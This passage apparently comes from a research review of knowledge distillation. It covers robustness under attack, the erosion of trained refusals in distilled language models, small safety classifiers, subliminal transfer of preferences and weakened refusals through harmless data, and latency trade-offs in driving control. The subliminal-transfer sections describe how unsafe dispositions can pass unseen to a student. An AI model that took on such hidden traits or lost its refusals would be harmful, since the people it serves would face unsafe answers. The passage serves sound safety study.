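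They then compared one confident and one uncertain teacher, using five methods of adversarial distillation with each. These are the averages for the students:

| Measure | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Drop from best point in training | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |

The choice of teacher changed accuracy under attack by about 10 points, while the choice of method changed it by 4 to 6. On unaltered pictures, the two groups of students differed in accuracy by less than a point, so testing only on those pictures would have revealed almost none of the difference under attack.

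The two teachers differ in more than confidence, so this comparison alone doesn't prove the explanation. But the same pattern appeared in a wider set of public teachers. Students were more robust if the teacher was uncertain about unlearnable pictures, and tended to be less robust if the teacher itself was more robust. Developers can therefore choose a teacher before they distill by training just one small model against attacks, collecting the training pictures it gets wrong at its best point, and measuring how uncertain each candidate teacher is about them.

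This finding also exposes a weakness in weighting examples by the teacher's steadiness. A large teacher may be steady on an example because it uses a feature that the student can't represent. Invariance weighting would then give the teacher's output the most weight on that example. Nobody seems to have tested whether this causes problems in language tasks, where the changes are rewrites rather than attacks.

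### Where the loss exceeds the average

In sentence inference and fact checking, distilled students trailed their teachers by two to eight times as much accuracy under shift as on the original test. In question matching, the same was true of MiniLM but not of DistilBERT. The gap probably also grows when models find answers in a passage, given how far students' scores fall, but we can't confirm this without the teachers' scores. The DeBERTa student's sentiment analysis was barely worse on Yelp, so a large extra loss there is unlikely. On damaged images or images in a new style, distillation mostly made students more robust than training without a teacher, though the teacher's lead may still be larger there than on familiar images. An unsuitable teacher can lower a student's accuracy under attack by ten points while hardly changing its ordinary accuracy.

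## Do a language model's trained refusals survive?

A language model can lose its refusals without any drop in its usual test scores, because tests of mathematics or translation contain no harmful requests. Small student models often answer more harmful requests after distillation. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same data can weaken refusals just as much, so the teacher may not be the cause.

Small language models are most useful when someone is waiting for the answer. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a filter for harmful prompts, gives chatbots and voice assistants as examples. On the Jetson AGX Thor, reading 8 billion 16-bit weights takes about 59 milliseconds per token, so a spoken sentence of 20 tokens takes at least 1.2 seconds. With 3 billion weights, the minimum is 0.44 seconds. A filter that screens messages must respond even faster, because it delays every message and most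 are harmless.

### How training creates refusals and can remove them

A model trained only to predict text will often continue a harmful request as readily as any other, so developers add a later stage of training. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes this stage. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If people prefer a polite refusal over instructions for making a weapon, the model learns to refuse.

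Later training on only harmless questions does not penalize a student for losing these refusals. If two students give identical answers to harmless questions, but one refuses harmful requests and the other answers them, both have the same loss. Whether the refusals survive therefore depends on the side effects of what else the student learns. If every training example is a request followed by a helpful answer, the student may well learn to help with everything.

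*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* examines a possible earlier cause, the similarity between the later training data and the data originally used to train the model to refuse.

### Distillation on harmless data

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested three students that had already learned to refuse. The Llama student has 3 billion weights and its teacher 8 billion, the Gemma student has 2 billion and its teacher 9 billion, and the Qwen student has 3 billion and its teacher 7 billion. Each student trained for eight passes on 11,435 harmless instructions with reference answers, so it saw a request being fulfilled more than 90,000 times. The loss counted the reference answers and the teacher's probabilities equally.

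The researchers also fine-tuned each starting student on the same data without a teacher. Their tests included HarmBench, which has 1,600 harmful prompts, and SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered, as judged by other language models. "Chat" and "plain" refer to the format of the training text.

| Student and test | Starting student | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat | Distilled, plain | Distilled, chat |
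|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Distillation in the chat format made the students less safe than they were before it in all six rows. The Llama student answered more than three times as many HarmBench requests as before, and the Gemma student answered more than three times as many SORRY-Bench requests.

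Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no teacher, did slightly more harm than distillation in three of the six rows. Distillation did more harm in the other three, but the difference was large only for Llama on HarmBench, at about 17 points. Even that difference depends on the loss. With reverse KL instead of forward KL, the Llama student answered 26.6% of HarmBench's requests, just four points more than the fine-tuned Llama, and the Gemma student answered 41.3% of SORRY-Bench's requests, 12 points fewer than the fine-tuned Gemma. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from further training on this kind of data, with or without a teacher.

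The paper also reports results for two other sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but its main table seems to mix fractions with percentages. On AdvBench, it lists 0.04 for the Llama student fine-tuned in the chat format and 4.99 for the distilled one. The 0.04 is much more plausibly a fraction, meaning 4%, in which case the two methods again had about equal rates of harmful answers. If it is a percentage, ordinary fine-tuning almost eliminated harmful answers.

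Ordinary fine-tuning in the chat format raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the 9-billion-weight Gemma model answered from 12% to 46%, so small size isn't the cause either. An appendix describes the teachers as fine-tuned models, so the Gemma teacher may have already lost many of its refusals, and its student could have copied some of that loss. The Qwen teacher answered 38.8% of the requests, more than its student did before distillation, so it had no better refusals to pass on.

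### Why the format matters

In the chat format, special markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. The plain format uses ordinary headings such as "Instruction" and "Response" instead. Budathoki and colleagues tested all the students above in the chat format, since that is how people normally use such models.

They suggest that a model learns to refuse in one setting, right after the marker that opens its own turn. Training on thousands of helpful answers in that position could weaken the link between the marker and refusing. With plain text, the student learns to be helpful in a different setting, so the link weakens less.

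To find out whose format mattered, they gave the teacher and the student different versions of the same text:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Plain | Chat | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Chat | Plain | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8% | 51.4% |

The researchers conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but the chat format did little harm when only the student used it. The large losses therefore seem to require both models to use it. This is hard to reconcile with the fine-tuned Gemma student, which had no teacher and still reached 53.2%. Taken at face value, the results imply that adding a teacher that read plain text prevented nearly all of that damage. The mixed-format students may also just have learned less, and the paper reports no usefulness scores alongside these results.

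The format also affects what happens inside the student. A language model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers in every layer. Averaging these lists over many harmful prompts and subtracting the average over many harmless ones gives the refusal direction, so called because earlier research found that refusals depend heavily on it. Budathoki and colleagues compared this direction before and after distillation using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction hasn't changed and 0 if the two are unrelated.

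| Student | Similarity after chat format | Similarity after plain format |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Llama | 0.75 | 0.97 |

In Gemma, the chat format also halved the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction, so the student distinguished them less clearly. Adding the original direction back into the plain-format students reduced the share of harmful answers on 40 test prompts from 15% to 5% in Llama and from about 10% to zero in the other two, so the direction does influence refusals.

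However, the change in direction is a poor measure of how many refusals are left. Llama's direction changed the least under the chat format, yet its HarmBench result worsened the most. With plain text, its direction barely changed, but the student still answered 30% of HarmBench's requests instead of 12%.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest training in the plain format and using the student in the chat format. This makes the student somewhat less useful than training in the chat format does. They measured usefulness with ROUGE-L, which scores how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Training in the plain format raised the Llama student's score from 19.8 to 24.8, while training in the chat format raised it to 29.0. The protection also applies only to the chat format. Given plain prompts, the plain-trained Gemma student answered 41% of SORRY-Bench's requests, compared with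 20% for the starting student. A developer whose product formats prompts differently from the test could therefore miss most of the damage.

### Training on a teacher's refusals

An obvious remedy is to include refusals in the training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, went further and used almost nothing else. They collected about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages, recorded the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three students on them. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages. The table shows the share of unsafe answers. (o1-mini itself gave 3.1%.)

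| Student | Before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on a safe model's answers made all three students less safe, although Llama's increase in unsafe answers was within the variation between training runs. Gemma's increase exceeded that variation, and its share of unsafe answers averaged 19.7% over several runs, about four times the original.

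A likely reason is that many of the answers weren't plain refusals. Another language model classified 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as borderline, meaning they were safe but discussed a sensitive subject in detail, such as the history of a war. o1-mini can keep such answers safe, but a student that copies its text may learn only to give long, informative answers to sensitive questions. When trained without the borderline examples, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before training. Gemma still gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as before, so these examples can't be the whole explanation.

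Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the students magnified the teacher's few weaknesses and forgot some of what they had learned before. All three students also got worse at school mathematics, by 5 to 8 percentage points, which is consistent with forgetting. Removing the borderline examples did not fix this decline.

Some of the new unsafe answers may reflect better language skills, since a model that can't write a coherent sentence in Swahili can't give harmful answers in it either. Before training, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were incoherent or irrelevant. After training, that share fell and the share of unsafe answers rose.

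This experiment is better evidence about imitation than about compression, because the students were finished models that copied another model's text, and nobody was trying to fit a large model's abilities into a smaller one. Larger students got worse too: a Llama model with 13 billion weights by 8.4 points, and a Gemma model with 12 billion by 6.8. The researchers also cite an unpublished study in which training on the teacher's probabilities harmed safety even more than training on its text.

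### Small safety classifiers

Safety transfers much better when it is the student's only task. A safety classifier, or guard model, is trained to detect harmful messages, so its training loss directly measures the ability developers want to keep.

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, used Llama Guard 3, a classifier with 8 billion weights, to label about 97,000 prompts. They trained several small students on these labels and tested them on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. The test labels did not come from the teacher.

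| Model | Weights | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Median latency on a desktop CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | not measured |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |

According to the paper, guard models with billions of weights take seconds per message on a CPU. The Qwen student is 16 times smaller than its teacher and blocked almost as many harmful prompts. It correctly handled only six more harmless prompts out of 600, so the two are about equally good there. Its latency figure is for an 8-bit version, which was slightly worse at recognizing the type of harm than the version in the accuracy columns.

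DistilBERT is fast enough for a 50-millisecond budget and blocked the largest share of harmful prompts, but it also blocked twice as many harmless ones as the teacher. If a service received 10,000 messages and 100 were harmful, DistilBERT would block 77 harmful messages and about 1,020 harmless ones at these rates, while the Qwen student would block 71 and about 380. Real messages should cause fewer false alarms, because many of the harmless test prompts were chosen to look harmful. Still, the paper's finding that 99% of the prompts the students block are harmful depends on a test set in which nine out of ten prompts are harmful.

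The teacher limits what the students can learn. All three models let through roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts, and every model, including the teacher, did badly on harmful advice. Here too, rare categories needed extra weight in training. Only about 1,300 of the training prompts concerned self-harm. Without the extra weight, the share of harmful prompts that a very small student blocked fell from 49% to 26%.

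The study has no student trained on labels from another source, so its results don't measure how much the teacher helped. A simple model that counts words and groups of letters, trained on the same labels, was slightly better than the Qwen and DistilBERT students at naming the type of harm on the standard test, but it blocked 25% of the harmless prompts.

Other designs reach similar speeds. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) lists several, including a pruned and quantized Llama Guard that runs in real time on phone processors. One version of the filter in *Reflex-Guard*, a small language model followed by a simple classifier, had a median latency of 41 milliseconds and a 99th-percentile latency of 326 milliseconds, so a voice assistant that waited for it would sometimes pause noticeably.

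### Unwanted traits in harmless data

Besides losing its own good behavior, a student model can pick up bad behavior from its teacher, even if nobody can see signs of it in the training data.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers.
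2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a student on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it often answers "cat".

Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student having started as the same model. In their explanation, the instruction changes the teacher's behavior in many small ways, including which numbers it tends to write. A student with the same original weights can most easily reproduce those numbers by changing in the same ways, so it also picks up the love of cats. A different model would have to change in other ways to produce the same numbers. In their tests, the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started as different models.

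Later studies disagree about how strict this condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found some transfer between families after training students on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. A Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training, while the Qwen student did so in 57 to 80%.

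In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models and also found transfer between models of different designs. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. When their designs differed, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. An effect this small is easy to miss in a few runs, which may explain why some studies found no such transfer.

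The training method matters too. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. The effect also depended on the instructions placed before each conversation. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers removed them, compared with 9% for the original model. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. However, Tang and colleagues observed subliminal learning in a small model while training all the weights.

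Number lists are an unusual way to distill a model, and more realistic methods seem to transfer preferences more easily. Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is partly because the teacher gives "bear" a slightly higher probability in many contexts, so the student can learn the preference from text that never mentions bears, and filtering the text alone would not have helped. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, much less of the preference passed on.

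### From favorite animals to safety

Weakened refusals can pass to a student in a similar way to a love of cats. König and colleagues weakened the refusals of two teachers to different degrees, had the teachers answer 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained copies of the original models on the answers. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model answered.

| Teacher's refusals | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
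|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Slightly weakened | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| Moderately weakened | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Strongly weakened | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Most weakened | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The paper reports the result as a transfer ratio, the increase in the student's share of harmful requests answered divided by the increase in the teacher's. For the most weakened Qwen teacher, the ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61, so the student's share rose about three-fifths as much as the teacher's. Llama students were almost unaffected until the teacher answered nearly every harmful request.

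In the top row, unlike in Budathoki and colleagues' results, training on harmless data did almost no harm if the teacher's refusals were intact. One possible reason is that these students trained on text from a copy of themselves, so they had little to change. They also trained on far fewer examples than the students in Budathoki and colleagues' study.

Developers rarely use a teacher the same size as the student, though. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary distillation, with teachers that were larger than the students and built from different models, though sometimes from the same family. As teachers, they made two versions of the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model, one more inclined to avoid harming people and the other more inclined to accept harm to get a job done. Both versions answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the researchers trained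 students with 7 to 8 billion weights on only the correct answers.

The researchers then gave the students scenarios in which a business goal conflicts with people's safety, and measured how often they avoided the harmful option. They also repeated the training without the tokens where the two teachers would have differed, about 2% of the total.

| Student | Training tokens | Taught by harm-avoiding teacher | Taught by harm-accepting teacher |
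|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | All | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Without differing tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% |
| Granite 4.1, 8 billion weights | All | 51.5% | 28.1% |
| Granite 4.1, 8 billion weights | Without differing tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% |

The choice of teacher made a difference of more than 20 percentage points, although both sets of answers were correct and unrelated to safety. Leaving out the differing tokens closed only part of the gap. Many of these tokens were everyday words such as "how" and "rather", so a person checking the data would have no reason to remove them.

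The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and the Granite student showed almost no difference. The teachers had no consistent effect on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench results, so a developer who tested only refusals would have missed the change in how the students weigh a task against someone's safety. That change may matter more for a model that controls a machine than for a chatbot.

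Good behavior can pass to a student in the same way. Tang and Yen's harm-avoiding teacher made students more cautious than before distillation, though also when only property was at risk. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) gave students a teacher deliberately trained to give harmful advice. The students picked up this behavior from harmless prompts, and on-policy distillation passed on more of it than training on the teacher's text did. A well-behaved teacher could also restore good behavior in a model that had lost it.

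## Can a fast student be safer than its slow teacher in a control loop?

A student model that makes more mistakes than its teacher can still be the safer driver if the teacher's answers arrive too late to be useful. Simulations support this for teachers that take half a second or more to answer. If the teacher takes only about 100 milliseconds, the student gains much less from its speed, and its extra mistakes can easily outweigh the gain.

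### What delay costs when braking

The distance a car covers while it waits for a command makes its stopping distance longer. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, add it to the usual formula:

d = v² / (2a) + vL

Here v is the car's speed, a is its strongest braking and L is the time between the camera image and the braking. For a car traveling at 30 meters per second that can slow by 8 meters per second every second, the first term is 56 meters. A latency of 100 milliseconds adds 3 meters, for a total stopping distance of 59 meters, and a latency of 1.5 seconds brings the total to 101. Suppose an overturned lorry comes into view 60 meters ahead. The car with the faster model stops just short of it, while the car with the slower one hits it at about 92 kilometers per hour.

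A less accurate student may recognize the lorry only when the car is closer to it. The student still stops the car sooner if this lost distance is less than v × (L_T − L_S), where v is the car's speed and L_T and L_S are the teacher's and the student's latencies. If the student takes 50 milliseconds, this limit is 43 meters when the teacher takes 1.5 seconds, but only 3 meters when the teacher takes 150 milliseconds.

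### How much delay a steering loop tolerates

Steering is a feedback loop in which the system repeatedly measures how far the car is from the middle of its lane and steers back towards the middle. Each correction takes effect a little after the deviation that caused it. When the car weaves from side to side, engineers express this lag in degrees, where 360° is one full weave. At a lag of 180°, the correction for being too far left takes effect when the car is already too far right, and pushes it further right.

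Whether the weaving then continues depends on how strong the correction is. A steering loop usually corrects slow weaving strongly and fast weaving weakly. At the crossover frequency, which lies in between, the correction is as large as the deviation. The phase margin is 180° minus the lag at that frequency, which is how much more lag the loop can take before the weaving sustains itself.

A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians to weaving at a frequency of ω radians per second. The longest delay the loop can tolerate, called the delay margin, is therefore roughly

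τ_max = φ / ω_c

where φ is the phase margin in radians and ω_c is the crossover frequency. With a phase margin of 45° (0.785 radians) and a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second, the delay margin is about 79 milliseconds. At that frequency, one full weave takes 628 milliseconds, and 45° is an eighth of it.

A car with a delay of exactly 79 milliseconds would never stop weaving, so engineers need to keep the delay well below that. In this example, each millisecond of delay reduces the phase margin by about 0.57°. A model that takes 34 milliseconds leaves about 26°, while one that takes 100 milliseconds makes the loop unstable.

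The model's latency is only part of the delay. The car also holds each command until the next one arrives, which adds about half the time between commands. If a model takes 60 milliseconds and starts each calculation as soon as it finishes the last, the effective delay is about 90 milliseconds. The loop can tolerate a delay of 60 milliseconds, but not 90.

Engineers can accommodate a slow model by making the whole loop slower. With a delay of one second and the same 45°, the crossover frequency must stay below 0.785 radians per second, or one weave every eight seconds. The car would be stable but could correct only slow drifts.

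### When speed makes up for lost accuracy

Suppose a crosswind pushes the car sideways at u meters per second, and the controller steers it back at a speed of ω_c times the offset it measures. The car settles where the two speeds are equal, which is at an offset of u/ω_c. If the model misjudges the car's position by b meters, the offset can be larger by b. Without delay, this simple loop has a phase margin of 90°. If engineers let an effective delay of L seconds use up half of that, they can set ω_c to 0.785/L, so

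offset ≈ 1.27 × u × L + b

The table uses a sideways push of 0.3 meters per second and invented values for the models.

| Model | Delay | Misjudgment | Offset from wind | Total offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 300 ms | 3 cm | 11.5 cm | 14.5 cm |
| Student | 50 ms | 8 cm | 1.9 cm | 9.9 cm |
| Teacher with faster software | 100 ms | 3 cm | 3.8 cm | 6.8 cm |

The student controls the car better than the original teacher, although it is much worse at judging the car's position. But if engineers can cut the teacher's delay to 100 milliseconds, the teacher controls the car better. In general, the student does better if its extra error in judging position is smaller than 1.27 × u × (L_T − L_S), where u is the strength of the disturbance and L_T and L_S are the teacher's and student's delays. The student's speed therefore helps most when the disturbance is strong and the teacher is very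 slow.

This formula covers only small position errors. If the student never recognizes the overturned lorry, the vehicle will hit it, however quickly the student produces commands.

Weng and Yun tested the trade-off between speed and perception by changing the size of the camera images given to a single driving network in the CARLA simulator. Smaller images require less computation but make traffic lights harder to see. They adapted the network to new image sizes partly by distillation, with the original network as the teacher. They set the delay artificially by holding back the network's commands, and ran each combination of image size and delay 12 times.

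| Images and delay | Runs with a collision | Lane crossings per run | Red lights run, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 50 ms | 2 | 6.7 | 42 |
| Full size, 100 ms | 1 | 9.8 | 14 |
| Small, 100 ms | 3 | 11.3 | 43 |
| Full size, 150 ms | 7 | 66.5 | 18 |

Small images at 50 milliseconds gave somewhat better lane keeping than full-size images at 100, but the car ran three times as many red lights. Few runs had a collision in either case. Fewer runs had a collision with small images at 100 milliseconds than with full-size images at 150, where more than half did, but the car still ran far more red lights with the small images.

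Nearly all runs reached the end of the route at delays up to 100 milliseconds, but at 200 milliseconds almost none did, whatever the image size. A control loop that runs out of phase margin would behave like this, although Weng and Yun did not measure the margin. If a teacher's delay is already well below the point where runs start to fail, making the model even faster may help little.

The best results came from using both image sizes. At delays of 50 and 100 milliseconds, the car had no collisions and ran 15 red lights when the network used full-size images near traffic lights and small ones elsewhere. Switching between sizes required knowing where the lights were. A real car could get their locations from a map, but a map would not show unexpected hazards such as an overturned lorry.

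### Driving scores that ignore delay

Most published driving scores do not count latency. Simulators usually run in synchronous mode, where the traffic stands still until the model produces its command, so a model that takes two seconds can score as well as one that takes 20 milliseconds. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes one way to correct this in CARLA. If the model takes longer than one simulation step, the car skips the updates it would have missed and keeps its previous steering, throttle and braking.

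In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how delay affects their driving system's score on Bench2Drive, a set of test routes in CARLA. The system scored 80.3 out of 100 with no added delay, 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 with 500 milliseconds, and 11.3 with one second. It takes 110 milliseconds per decision, so its real-time score would probably be closer to 75.6 than to 80.3.

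### Latency as a pass-or-fail test

In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), Huang and colleagues argue that engineers should reject any model too slow for the machine before comparing scores. They first timed each model on an RTX A6000 graphics card. Older driving networks took 63 to 85 milliseconds per plan, while every model with a language component or a video-based world model took half a second to four seconds.

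They then ran some of the models on Bench2Drive with a deadline of 500 or 200 milliseconds. For each planning call, the simulator looked up the next latency in the model's record. If that latency exceeded the deadline, the simulator discarded the new command and repeated the last on-time command. The car braked until the first command arrived on time. They tested five routes in each of three simulated towns and repeated each route two or three times with different random traffic.

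Without a deadline, the language-based model ORION completed 97% of the length of its routes. Each planning call takes it about 1,020 milliseconds, so with a deadline it was late on all 36,000 calls, never left the start, and had no collisions. This result depends heavily on the simulator's rule of discarding late commands. If the simulator had applied them instead, ORION would have moved and might well have crashed.

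SimLingo, another language-based model, did move under a 500-millisecond deadline, presumably because some of its calls finished in time. The table compares it with TCP, an older network that takes 63 milliseconds and completed as much of its routes with the deadlines as without. Each cell shows the share of the route completed, then the share of runs with a collision.

| Town | SimLingo, no deadline | SimLingo, 500 ms deadline | TCP, no deadline |
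|---|---|---|---|
| Town 13 | 100%, 0% | 48%, 80% | 87%, 7% |
| Town 3 | 84%, 7% | 48%, 80% | 58%, 60% |
| Town 12, in fog | 88%, 27% | 58%, 90% | 81%, 60% |

SimLingo drove better than TCP in all three towns when the simulator waited for its output, but worse when the simulator kept running. TCP isn't distilled from SimLingo, but the reversal shows how a fast, weaker student could outperform a slow teacher. Still, TCP collided in 60% of its Town 3 runs, so replacing SimLingo with it would have left a very dangerous car. With a 200-millisecond deadline, SimLingo's car never moved, so in that test a tighter deadline produced fewer collisions.

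### Old images and old commands

Safety depends on how the controller uses late outputs as well as how late they are. If the car repeats an old command whose acceleration is wrong by 2 meters per second squared, it is 25 centimeters out of place after half a second and 1 meter after one second. These errors add to those that already compound when any driving model trained by imitation runs in a closed loop.

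Huang and colleagues also froze the camera images in random bursts of up to one or three seconds, while the models kept planning with the car's current speed and position. SimLingo still had no collisions in Town 13, and the other models had about as many as before or slightly more. The researchers conclude that driving systems tolerate old images but not old commands. However, the test's settings imply that each camera was frozen only about a tenth to a quarter of the time, whereas a slow model is always late.

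One way to compensate for a slow model is to have it plan a path that a fast controller follows. Three attempts to add this to an existing system failed because the controller treated every plan as starting at the car's current position. By the time a late plan arrived, its first points were behind the car, and the path folded back on itself. In the version that got furthest, the car completed 7% of the route and collided every time.

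Fine-tuning can't fix a latency problem either. The model can learn to predict where the car will be when its command takes effect, but it can't react to a pedestrian who steps out during the delay. Distillation can help because the student's design may be faster.

### Slow models on a real vehicle

The same team then tested several models on a full-scale vehicle at up to 4 meters per second. A fast controller followed each plan using the vehicle's current position, and the researchers set a deadline of 1.2 seconds for a new plan. They measured the total delay from the camera image to the finished plan, which can be much longer than the model's calculation alone. A model called DriveVA took 1.03 seconds to calculate a plan, but the total delay was typically 1.50 seconds, which is over the deadline.

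Five models drove a 143-meter route in a closed-loop test. DriveVA and ReCogDrive had the highest benchmark scores of the four models with scores, but both missed the deadline, and they finished none of their ten trips. The three models that met the deadline finished 14 of their 15 trips.

This fits the idea that latency is a pass-or-fail test, but delay may not be the main cause of the failures. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds, which can hardly explain five failed trips. In a separate test, DriveVA followed plans based on images that were typically 2.3 seconds old. Safety drivers took over seven times, but a rater who did not know how the controller was using the plans attributed only one takeover to old commands. LTF, one of the models that passed, still finished all three of its trips when the researchers delayed its plans until they were about as old as DriveVA's.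 DriveVA uses one camera, whereas LTF uses three and failed both trips when the researchers blacked out its side views.

With two seconds of added delay, LTF failed both its trips. At 4 meters per second, a vehicle that follows plans properly can tolerate far more delay than the 79 milliseconds in the steering example. It may not tolerate as much on a motorway, where a car covers about 68 meters in 2.3 seconds.

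Some systems deal with a slow model by stopping the car between commands. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran and colleagues found that this made steering slower, because the test car turned its wheels only once it was rolling. From a standstill, the car typically took 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a steering change, compared with 1.9 seconds when already moving.

### Keeping the slow model in the background

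A system can run the large model alongside a small one instead of replacing it. In *SWIFT*, a video model with 2 billion weights runs on its own GPU and processes the recent camera images once per second, taking about 0.94 seconds each time. On a second GPU, a planner with 0.3 billion weights combines the latest camera images with the video model's most recent results and produces a new path in 110 milliseconds.

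Those results are between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old when the planner uses them, so Wang and colleagues trained the video model to represent what is likely to happen over the next two seconds. The planner can see a pedestrian who has just stepped out, but it has to react without the large model's help. If only the large model can recognize an unusual danger, the relevant results reach the planner at least a second late. The system also needs two data-center GPUs, while a distilled student can replace the large model entirely.

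### RT-VLA: where the speed came from

Unlike these tests, *RT-VLA* (June 2026) compares a distilled driver with its own teacher, SimLingo, the model that collided in most runs under a deadline. Huang and colleagues, who did not run the deadline study, measured the latencies on an A100, a data-center GPU.

| Model | Driving score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo (teacher), with language | 85.1 | 1,544 ms |
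| SimLingo-BASE, without language | 85.9 | 41 ms |
| *RT-VLA* student, with language | 85.2 | 196 ms |
| *RT-VLA* student, without language | 85.2 | 34 ms |

The student is 45 times as fast as its teacher when it drives without producing language. Nearly all of the speedup comes from leaving out the language. SimLingo-BASE, an earlier version of the teacher that drives but produces no language, took 41 milliseconds, so the smaller design accounts for only 7 of the 1,510 milliseconds saved. In the steering example, saving those 7 milliseconds adds about 4° of phase margin.

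Distillation sped up the language part more, cutting the time with commentary from 1,544 to 196 milliseconds. That is still too long for the example's steering loop, but the student doesn't need to comment while it drives. The car can record its camera images, and engineers can run the language part on them afterwards to get an account of what went wrong. This account describes the scene and the student's apparent plan, but it comes from a separate part of the model that didn't influence the driving.

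This design needed distillation, since it scored only 34 without a teacher. But SimLingo-BASE drives slightly better in almost the same time without distillation, so a company that doesn't need commentary could have started with that model.

The scores almost certainly come from a simulator that pauses until the model responds. A car that received its commands 1.5 seconds late would be very unlikely to score 85, given how SimLingo drove with a 500-millisecond deadline. The student would easily meet that deadline, so it would probably be much safer than the full teacher in real time, though nobody has published that test.

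The paper shows two scenes in which the student acts sooner. In one, each model has to drive a car out of a parking space and merge into traffic. The student has begun the maneuver after 1.5 seconds, while the teacher takes 27.5 seconds. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's latency, but the paper doesn't describe any change to the simulator that would let latency affect the driving. If the simulator paused until each model responded, the difference must have another cause, such as the student accepting smaller gaps. Two selected scenes aren't enough to establish the cause.

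*RT-VLA* does not break down its scores by scenario or type of mistake, although its training data covers 15 kinds of scenario. Two models with the same overall score could therefore differ in how dangerous their mistakes are. Suppose running a red light costs 30% of a route's score and hitting a pedestrian costs 50%. Over 220 routes, a car that runs 50 red lights and a car that hits 30 pedestrians would both lose 6.8 points from their average score. The paper shows examples of the student running a red light, leaving its route and driving into the car ahead, but does not report how often these mistakes happen or whether the teacher makes them too. It warns that the student may inherit the teacher's errors and be unreliable in rare situations.

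### RAPiD: fewer collisions, with help

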